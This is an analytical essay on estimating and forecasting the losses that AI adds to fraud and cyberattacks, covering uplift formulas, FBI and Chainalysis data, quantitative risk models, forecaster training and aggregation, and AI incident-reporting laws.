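Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. A forecaster can still average estimates from the two views, because the average summarizes two possible futures and the actual future need not resemble it.

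In the bank's case, suppose reported losses in 2028 will be $30 billion if the old rate holds and $70 billion if AI breaks it, with a 30% chance of a break. The average is $42 billion, just above the $41.8 billion that counts as doubling, but there is a 70% chance that losses won't double, so it would be misleading to report that they are expected to. The bank should ask for the probability of each outcome as well as the average, because a budget based on $42 billion of losses would be too large if the old rate holds and far too small if it breaks.

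## Estimating how much crime AI adds

Anyone who forecasts that AI will increase crime has to estimate by how much. Most published figures don't measure that increase, because they count all crimes in which offenders used AI, including some that would have happened anyway. For example, a fraudster who used to write convincing emails may now have a chatbot write them and steal the same amount from the same people. The figures would include those thefts even though AI added nothing to the total.

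The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its figures for 2025, recording 22,364 of them with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, twice the average for other complaints, but this doesn't mean that AI doubled what thieves took. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cost victims a lot with or without AI. The average loss for investment scams of all kinds was about $118,000, based on the 72,984 complaints reported in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

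*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026), a summary of a Consumer Federation of America estimate, shows how easily losses that involved AI can be mistaken for losses that AI added. It puts Americans' total losses at about seven times the FBI's figure and says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That number appears to be the FBI's count of AI-related losses, $893 million, multiplied by seven. But the FBI's total already includes the $893 million, and nobody has shown that the thieves would have stolen nothing without AI.

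Comparing criminals who use AI with those who don't can also mislead. Chainalysis, the blockchain tracing firm, found that scam operations with payment links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. But Investment Executive reports that the firm started from known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, and large gangs are probably more likely to buy them. If the buyers already took three times as much as other gangs, AI would only have to increase their takings by half to produce the same gap. Comparing the same gangs before and after they bought the tools would be a much better test.

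### From involvement to added losses

A better estimate takes four steps.

1. Estimate the baseline, B, which is what losses would be in the chosen year if criminals had no AI.
2. Estimate s, the share of those baseline losses caused by offenders who now use AI.
3. Estimate the uplift, u, which is how much more those offenders take with AI than they would without it. An uplift of 0.5 means half as much again.
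4. Estimate d, the fraction of the extra losses that defenders prevent with AI of their own.

Total losses, L, are then:

L = B(1 + s·u·(1 − d))

Suppose, for illustration, that B is $20 billion, s is 0.4, u is 0.5 and d is 0.3. The offenders who use AI would have stolen $8 billion without it. AI lets them take $4 billion more, and defenders stop $1.2 billion of that. Losses rise by $2.8 billion, or 14%, to $22.8 billion. Someone who mistook the share of offending that uses AI for the increase AI caused would report a rise of 40%.

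Offenders who use AI take $10.8 billion of the $22.8 billion, so AI is involved in 47% of losses even though it raises losses by only 14%. The added losses equal the losses that involve AI multiplied by v ÷ (1 + v), where v is u(1 − d), or 0.35 in this case. With the same v, about $230 million of the FBI's $893 million would be added losses. The whole $893 million would count as added only if none of those thefts would have happened without AI.

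The FBI's total for 2025, $20.877 billion, already includes crimes committed with AI, so for 2025 it belongs on the left of the formula, as L, rather than in place of the invented baseline of $20 billion. Dividing it by 1.14 gives a baseline of $18.3 billion and an added loss of about $2.6 billion. A forecaster who uses the FBI total as the baseline for a later year can avoid double counting by limiting s and u to AI use beyond the 2025 level.

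Skipping the other steps and treating any rise above the old trend as the work of AI gives an answer that depends almost entirely on the trend chosen, and neither of the following trends gives a believable one. If reported losses would otherwise have stayed at their 2022 level, AI added more than $10 billion by 2025. If they would have kept growing at the pace of 2020 to 2022, they would have reached about $40 billion, which would mean AI cut losses by nearly half.

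The formula also doesn't work for crimes that didn't exist before AI, because any uplift on a baseline of zero is still zero. Those crimes need a separate estimate. The value of d can exceed 1, because banks and software companies can also use AI against crimes committed without it. With d at 1.2, losses in the example fall to $19.2 billion.

### Which input matters most

The table applies the formula to the FBI's 2025 total, varying one input at a time and keeping the others at their values in the example. The ranges are judgements partly based on data. The low end for s is close to the FBI's 4%, which the bureau says may be an undercount, and the high end for u is well below the Chainalysis gap.

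| Input | Range | Losses AI added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offending that uses AI (s) | 0.05 to 0.6 | $0.4 billion to $3.6 billion |
| Uplift (u) | 0.1 to 2 | $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion |
| Extra losses that defenders prevent (d) | 0.6 to 0 | $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion |

Uplift accounts for a little over half of the uncertainty in s·u·(1 − d), the share for about two-fifths, and defence for the small remainder. This assumes that the three inputs are independent, that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that the logarithms of s, u and 1 − d follow bell curves. The combined 90% range for added losses is about $140 million to $5.5 billion. Setting all three inputs to their extremes at once would give a wider range, from about $40 million to $11 billion, but all three are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

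The inputs may not be independent, because criminals adopt AI fastest where it helps them most. One remedy is to apply the formula to each type of crime separately and add up the results.

The baseline for a future year also needs a range. If losses would otherwise stay flat, the baseline for 2028 is $20.9 billion. If they would grow by 26% a year, as they did in 2025, it is $41.8 billion. The gap between these two baselines is far larger than anything AI adds in the central case.

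The global baseline is even less certain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and combined victim surveys with figures for security spending. Its central estimate was about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Some AI companies treat added damage of about $100 billion as a reason for stronger precautions. To reach that threshold, AI would have to raise cybercrime damage by 20% on the central estimate, by 10% at the top of the range, and by 100% at the bottom. GovAI warns that the data are too poor to show a gradual AI-driven rise directly, even after it has happened.

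### Measuring the inputs

Experiments can measure part of the help AI gives attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences in the trial could have been due to chance. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, which suggests that it helped them get started more than finish.

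The effect of an 18-point rise on u depends on the starting success rate. A rise from 20% to 38% nearly doubles the number of successes, while a rise from 60% to 78% adds less than a third. Speed also affects u. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference could also be chance. If technical work were all that limited them, they could attempt about twice as many attacks. Safeguards affect the result too, since half of the people with AI had a request refused. Aguirre and colleagues measured what AI added with safeguards in place. The biology trial with 153 novices used models without safety filters, so it measured what AI could add if safeguards failed.

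The share of offending that uses AI is harder to measure, because victims often can't tell whether AI was used. Studies of criminal forums, such as the one by Hughes and colleagues, can show which criminal trades have adopted AI, but not how much money those trades take. GovAI suggests looking for AI-written code in samples of malicious software and for changes in whom fraud gangs hire. Changes in hiring can mislead, though, because a gang that replaces half its staff with chatbots and steals the same amount makes more profit even though AI has added no crime.

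Incident reports add detail about how offenders use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches a year of Anthropic's investigations to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use. This kind of mapping can show which parts of an attack offenders use AI for, but not what share of all attacks involve AI, because it leaves out attacks made without AI and most of those made with other companies' models.

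Prices in criminal markets can show where AI has removed a shortage. If AI makes persuasive messages plentiful, the price of scripts and translations should fall. If gangs then steal more than they can easily launder, launderers' fees should rise. If scripts and translations get cheaper but laundering fees don't rise, that would suggest AI has made fraud cheaper to run without yet increasing the amount stolen.

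To measure d, a bank could introduce AI screening for a random half of its customers a few months before the rest and compare the two groups' losses. The value of d will change over time. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) expect AI to help attackers most in the first weeks or months after a more capable model comes out, because users take time to install fixes even if software companies can write them faster. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a fix, though installation is now faster, at least for Windows. Defenders may start to benefit after six to 12 months, as software checked with AI replaces older versions.

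### Bottlenecks

Uplift depends on what was limiting the offender. Suppose a gang's staff can persuade victims to send £100,000 a week, and its launderers can move £120,000. If AI makes the staff ten times as productive, they could bring in £1 million a week. But the launderers can still move only £120,000, so the gang steals only 20% more. A trial that tested only the staff would show the tenfold gain and greatly overestimate the uplift.

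The limit that laundering places on theft can rise, because gangs can buy laundering as a service. Fast-growing Chinese-language laundering networks have handled about a fifth of illicit cryptocurrency over the past five years, according to Bloomberg Government. If such networks can launder money as fast as thieves steal it, AI's effect on losses will be larger than the 20% for the invented gang. A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether AI removes the present bottleneck and how quickly the next one can widen.

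Removing a single bottleneck can multiply output when everything else is in place. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that AI has done this for romance and investment scams. Previously, a trained person had to keep each conversation going for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many victims a gang could work on at once. Chainalysis found that operations linked to AI sellers made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. That is nine times as many transfers a day for 4.5 times as much money, so if the operations lasted about equally long, each transfer brought in half as much. This is consistent with AI letting gangs pursue more and smaller payments, but large gangs would also make more transfers without AI.

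Computer worms are a cleaner example. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months other attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. The attackers already had the motive and most of the skills, and the leak gave them the exploits, which were the hardest part to make.

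Help with the hardest step of an attack can raise its chance of success far more than help with an easy step. If an attack has four steps, three with a 90% chance of success and one with a 5% chance, it succeeds 3.6% of the time. Raising one of the easy steps to 100% increases that to 4.1%, while raising the hard step to 50% increases it to 36%.

Some attacks have no single hard step. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to do $100 billion of damage, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. It found no single narrow technical bottleneck, so an AI model that only wrote better exploits would help much less with such an attack than with a worm.

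### Models of AI-enabled attacks

The research group SaferAI has published the most detailed attempt to put numbers on all this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model estimates yearly losses as:

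number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs victims $200,000. Annual losses are then $20 million. If AI raises each of these four numbers by only 20%, losses roughly double, to about $41 million, because the increases multiply.

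To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into steps from the MITRE catalogue, such as getting into a network, gaining wider permissions and moving to other machines. An attacker has to succeed at every step. Baseline values came mostly from data gathered before criminals used AI widely. To link AI's abilities to each value, the team used two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked experts questions of the form "If an AI model could solve tasks up to this difficulty, how likely would the attacker be to succeed at this step?"

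Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. They gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in it, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. They covered only one case, ransomware attacks on small firms, for which each expert had to give about 50 estimates. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight cases, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. The team then used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges, to produce a range for total losses.

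The AI of late 2025 raised modeled expected losses in seven of the nine cases, most of all in amateur phishing. Which of the four inputs contributed most to the increase varied by case, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. In the ransomware case, AI shifted the bottleneck from gaining wider permissions to moving between machines.

Estimated losses fell in two cases, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, but this reflects the method more than crime itself. Claude's answers suggested that AI tools would sometimes slow or mislead skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very expensive outcomes and so lowered the average. Where Claude and the human experts estimated the same case, they mostly agreed on probabilities, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.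 The experts' estimates of the total increase were much larger, sometimes more than ten times Claude's, so the other eight results may be too low.

SaferAI's models hold defences constant, which means setting d to zero in the formula. They also assume that criminals have full access to AI's dangerous abilities, as if safeguards never worked. The team hasn't yet checked the models against real incidents and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

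Halstead and Righetti built a simpler model of one threat: worms that destroy or lock data. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiplied the chance that the class could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. They combined the five results to get the chance of at least one attack, then multiplied that by the likely damage. To estimate uplift, they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months, and that anyone could download the AI model without safeguards.

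Under that assumption, expected losses from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The researchers also asked cyber security experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each survey round, to estimate the overall risk directly. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% with the uplift, 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the chance without the uplift.

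The survey's dollar figures are less convincing. The median expert expected worms to cost $15 billion in 2026 without the uplift and $67 billion with it. But worms of this kind have cost only about $1 billion a year since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the survey's baseline implausible. The ratio of the two estimates is more useful than the dollar totals, which depend on that baseline. The same proportional rise would add $52 billion a year to the experts' baseline but only about $3.5 billion to the historical one.

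These forecasts may have put the uplift too late. The median expert expected AI to provide it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large improvement at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti don't think their condition has been met, because nobody has released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that such a version would meet it.

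### Do multiplied guesses give false precision?

A model that multiplies many guesses can produce a precise number that is badly wrong. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten inputs. Suppose a model multiplies ten guesses, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all ten are off by that much in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 58. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and the result will usually be within a factor of about 3.6 of the true value. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because an expert who overrates AI at one step will probably overrate it at every step.

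A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that the model's structure may be wrong even if its inputs are right. Attacks may increase sharply once they become very profitable, and victims may spend far more on defence once losses mount, but a model that just multiplies its inputs leaves out both effects. The commenter would instead ask experts to estimate total damage directly, since they can allow for such effects in their heads. If experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and using a single formula hides that disagreement.

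SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that this might not apply to its own models. Its better argument is that a breakdown shows where the risk comes from, so a defender can see which step to strengthen and a critic can dispute a particular number. The group points to the first such study of nuclear reactors, in 1975. The American regulator partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. The comparison is limited because criminals, unlike faulty valves, respond to better defences.

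The reply justifies building such models but doesn't show that their totals are accurate. Halstead and Righetti review research showing that simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse, which is a reason to use four inputs rather than forty. They also recommend wide ranges and treat their results as guides to the order of magnitude. Asking experts to estimate the total directly as well is a useful check, because comparing the two methods can show which estimates to distrust. In their study, both methods implied that AI would raise the risk several times over, but the experts' direct estimate of baseline losses was more than ten times the historical average.

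## Asking forecasters, resolving the questions and updating

Nobody has measured most of the numbers needed to estimate AI-enabled crime, such as how much more a fraud gang steals once it uses AI, so forecasters have to supply them by judgement. Psychologists have tested ways of improving such judgements since the 1980s, mostly on questions about world politics, and some of their findings are useful for forecasting crime.

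### Writing questions that can resolve

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for evidence on how forecasts of ten years or more had turned out and found little to learn from, largely because of how the forecasts were written. For example, we can't check a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because it gives no level of accuracy that would count as "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to check (it reached about 370).

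Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to resolve if the data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but reviewers found only two sources for the actual figure. The two disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities or a simple baseline for comparison. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran even the best-known forecasting exercises never checked how their forecasts turned out.

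Some events, such as an AI "carrying out" an attack, are hard to define in advance. For these, question writers can name the people who will decide whether the event happened. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Muehlhauser's review, cites a Metaculus question about a disputed energy technology. The question named two judges, and a panel of three physicists who would vote if the judges disagreed. However, forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what will happen.

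The two model questions below apply these lessons to AI misuse.

| | AI-related losses | A billion-dollar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will complaints that the FBI classes as AI-related make up at least 10% of all losses reported to its complaint centre for 2027? | Will a deliberate cyber attack that begins in 2027, 2028 or 2029 cost its victims at least $1 billion, with AI having written or run the code that did the damage? |
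| Source | The centre's annual report for 2027, as first published | Losses that victims state in audited accounts or regulatory filings, added together. For AI's part, a public finding by a court or by the US, British or EU authorities |
| Deadline for evidence | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2031 |
| Awkward cases | Later revisions don't count. The question is void if the FBI drops the category or redefines it | Ransoms and lost sales count, but falls in share prices don't. Break-ins through the same program or supplier count as one attack |
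| Disputes | Two named judges decide. If they disagree, a third, also named in advance, has the casting vote | Three named judges, from insurance, law and incident response, decide by majority |

The fraud question uses AI-related complaints' share of losses, which was about 4% in 2025, so that growth in all online fraud can't by itself make it come true. The question about the billion-dollar attack relies on losses that companies have stated, because outside estimates for NotPetya differed more than tenfold. It also combines two claims, so forecasters should give a probability for each. If they give a 30% chance of such an attack, and a 40% chance that the authorities would find that AI had played this part in it if one happened, the answer is 12%. Neither this question nor the fraud question measures uplift.

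### Choosing the forecasters

The best experiments on preparing forecasters come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to forecast the answers to questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Tetlock, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training.

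The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year the project also "tracked" its best performers by placing 60 of them, roughly the top 2%, in teams of their own. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives second-year Brier scores on Brier's original scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

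| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%. Untrained teams did 18% better than untrained individuals, and trained teams did 28% better. Superforecasters had half the error of untrained individuals, but the project didn't pick them at random, so their scores reflect both their talent and the benefit of working with other good forecasters. They didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their success had been luck.

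Training is the cheapest of these measures, and it improved scores by 6% to 12% in each of the tournament's four years. However, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Even so, untrained people working alone did barely better than chance in the first week after a question opened, and questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days.

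Experts may be a better choice than superforecasters for some questions about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But on four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

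Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Because forecasters can err in either direction, a panel on AI misuse should include people who know the models well and people who know how often feared crimes don't happen. It should forecast capability and harm separately.

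### From a few months to a decade

Someone planning for AI-enabled attacks may need a figure for 2036, which is much further ahead than any forecast the Good Judgment Project tested. Tetlock was once pessimistic about forecasting that far ahead. He and Michael Horowitz wrote, in an article excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), that most experts looking five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps".

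Tetlock's later evidence is more encouraging. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In the table, Brier scores use today's scale, and skill compares each group with a hypothetical forecaster who knew the overall rate of change in advance.

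| | Specialists' Brier score | Specialists' skill | Others' Brier score | Others' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.56 | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.24 | 0.092 | 0.28 |

Both groups showed skill, but specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. Errors also grew about 2.5 times faster on border questions than on nuclear ones as forecasts looked further ahead. The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. A single event, such as a nuclear war before 2022, would have wiped out the specialists' advantage. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the questions were fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good.

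The Good Judgment Project's own data suggest that some people can forecast with skill at least a year ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that point, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

How much of this carries over to rare crimes depends on the crime. Building a nuclear weapon takes a government years of partly visible work, and specialists know which few governments might try. An attack meant to black out a country for a week may be similar, because few groups could attempt it. But anyone with a phone can start committing fraud or making sexual deepfakes tomorrow, and the software changes every few months. A ten-year probability for these crimes is closer to a guess, so forecasters would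 do better with a series of one-year questions.

Forecasting methods should carry over to AI misuse better than forecasters' reputations, because looking up a base rate and averaging several people's answers don't depend on the subject. A good record on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right on distant ones. In the existential-risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

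Scoring will also take a long time to show who is good at forecasting rare events. If a kind of attack has a 3% chance of happening in each case, a forecaster who says 3% would need nearly 1,200 independent questions to score clearly better than one who says 1%.

The answer scale matters too. Tetlock and colleagues used steps of ten percentage points and told people to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of answers were zero. This hides the difference between 4% and one in a million. For serious misuse, it is better to ask forecasters, "One chance in how many?"

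Forecasters should also give figures for one year and for ten, because people often misjudge how risk accumulates. If the yearly chance is f and stays the same, the chance of at least one event in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 3% chance every year gives a 26% chance of at least one event in ten years. A forecaster who answers 3% for next year and 5% for the decade either expects the risk to fall sharply or hasn't compared the two answers.

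### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on short questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. As a team, the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The professionals' lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

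Other comparisons point the same way but are more disputed. In July 2026 the institute behind the existential-risk tournament published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its own ongoing test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the company hadn't found models equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small and that it sells superforecasters' predictions. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that none of the test's 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market prices they had been shown. This seriously limits how far the test's results apply to AI misuse, since hardly any questions about misuse have a market price to copy.

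All these contests also use questions that resolve soon. Those in *FutureEval Spring Results* resolved between January and May 2026, and a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Researchers can't easily use old predictions about internet catastrophes or phone malware to test models' long-range forecasting, because the models' training data include how those predictions turned out.

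Bots are attractive for misuse questions mainly because they can answer 500 variants of a question every week, which no panel of experts would agree to do. An analyst could use the answers to see whether a forecast changes when the threshold moves from $1 billion to $2 billion, or to find contradictions between one-year and ten-year forecasts. But bots that run on the same underlying model are likely to share its mistakes, so ten of them agreeing is weaker evidence than ten people agreeing. Until their long-range record is known, it is sensible to run them alongside human forecasters. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political questions, publishing forecasts from experts, a crowd and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasons.

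### Combining the answers

Combining forecasts usually improves them. In the existential-risk tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat a prediction of "no change". The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts and may have beaten "no change", but it didn't beat a simple extension of the trend.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a crime at 10%, 20% and 40%. The plain average is 23%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

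1. Convert each forecast to odds: 0.10/0.90 = 0.111, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.40/0.60 = 0.667.
2. Multiply the three and take the cube root, which gives 0.265.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.265/1.265 = 21%.

The two methods differ little here, but they can differ greatly for rare events. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, the average is 5% and the geometric method gives 1%. If the second forecaster then says 0.01%, the average hardly changes, while the geometric result falls to 0.3%. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric method had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average. Few of those questions were about events as rare as a catastrophic attack, so the scores don't show which method is better for such events.

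The geometric method also has two weaknesses that matter for misuse. A single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, so the organiser has to forbid zeros. The method is also unsuitable when the forecasts rest on rival theories, only one of which can be true. If one engineer gives a roof a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a billion, the geometric result is about 0.003%, even though the roof isn't safe to sleep under. The plain average is safer in such cases, including when combining a forecast that assumes AI will make past crime rates a poor guide with one that assumes it won't.

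The choice of forecasters matters more than the formula used to combine their forecasts. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. The spread of the forecasts is also worth publishing, because a bank learns something different when three people all say 20% than when they say 1%, 1% and 58%, even though both sets average 20%.

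### Incident reports as outcome data

New laws will soon produce data on serious AI incidents. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

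These reports will cover little ordinary crime. The incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury and harm from a "catastrophic risk", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A gang's theft of $5 million using a chatbot would not normally qualify. The yearly count may therefore be close to zero, so it would be better to ask forecasters whether any qualifying misuse will happen than to ask them about a trend.

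Outsiders will also have trouble checking the count. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests and required only anonymised, aggregated information in the summary. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies may have trade secrets removed even from the copies lawmakers see. If the summary doesn't separate misuse from accidents, nobody can use it to resolve a question about misuse.

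Changes in reporting could make the California figures rise or fall without any change in the danger. The state will review each year which models and developers the law covers, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Suppose ten developers report three incidents each, and the next year the law covers 15 developers that report three each. The total would rise from 30 to 45, although no developer had more incidents than before. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the office may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. If it does, the state's total might leave out some incidents and fall for that reason alone.

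Delays can push incidents into a later year's count. The summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so clearing a backlog would look like a surge in incidents. The two states' different deadlines can also put the same incident in different years. If a developer discovers an incident on 28 December, it should report it to New York by the end of the year but might not report it to California until 12 January.

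Two public databases cover many more kinds of harm than the state laws do, including scams and deepfakes. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can add to, draws mostly on news stories, and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that also collects them. But their counts rise when journalists become more interested in AI or when editors add old cases, and they miss frauds that the press never reported.

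A forecaster can guard against most of these effects when writing the question. The question should count incidents by the date they happened, compare only developers that the law covered in both years, and be void if the definition changes. Tracking a second data series also helps. If the FBI's figure for AI-related investment fraud doubles while its figure for all investment fraud stays flat, either victims have become more willing to mention AI or criminals have switched to it, and neither would mean that AI had added to the losses.

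### Scoring and revising

Somebody other than the forecaster should do the scoring. Open Philanthropy's staff usually score their own predictions about their grants, and the organization lists this as a source of bias. For rare and serious harms, a logarithmic score is a useful addition to the Brier score. It gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event happens, where p is the stated probability. Forecasters who said 1% and 0.01% before a disaster would have almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% would have an infinite logarithmic score.

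Revising a forecast means estimating how much more likely the news would be if the event were coming than if it weren't. Suppose a forecaster gives the billion-dollar attack a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A security firm then reports that a gang has used AI to break into 50 companies. If that report is three times as likely when the larger attack is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, and the forecast rises to 25%. If the report is equally likely either way, the forecast should stay at 10%. Writing down these ratios before the news arrives makes it harder to adjust them to suit a conclusion.

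Forecasts also need updating when no attack occurs. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance of an attack within four years should fall to about 11% once two of those years have passed without one. Forecasters who leave the number at 20% have in effect doubled their estimate of the yearly risk.

People can revise too much as well as too little. Good Judgment describes a question about American interest rates on which superforecasters "barely budged" after prominent news because the central bank itself had given no signal, and they were right. In the surveys on AI and biological risk, forecasters may have revised too little, since the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3% after AI had passed the test that experts had said would raise it.

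### A checklist for someone else's forecast

- What would prove it wrong, and by what date?
- Does it give a probability, or only the share of a survey that agreed?
- Is it about what AI will be able to do, or about the damage people will do with it?
- Which past cases supply the base rate, and do they include cases where nothing happened?
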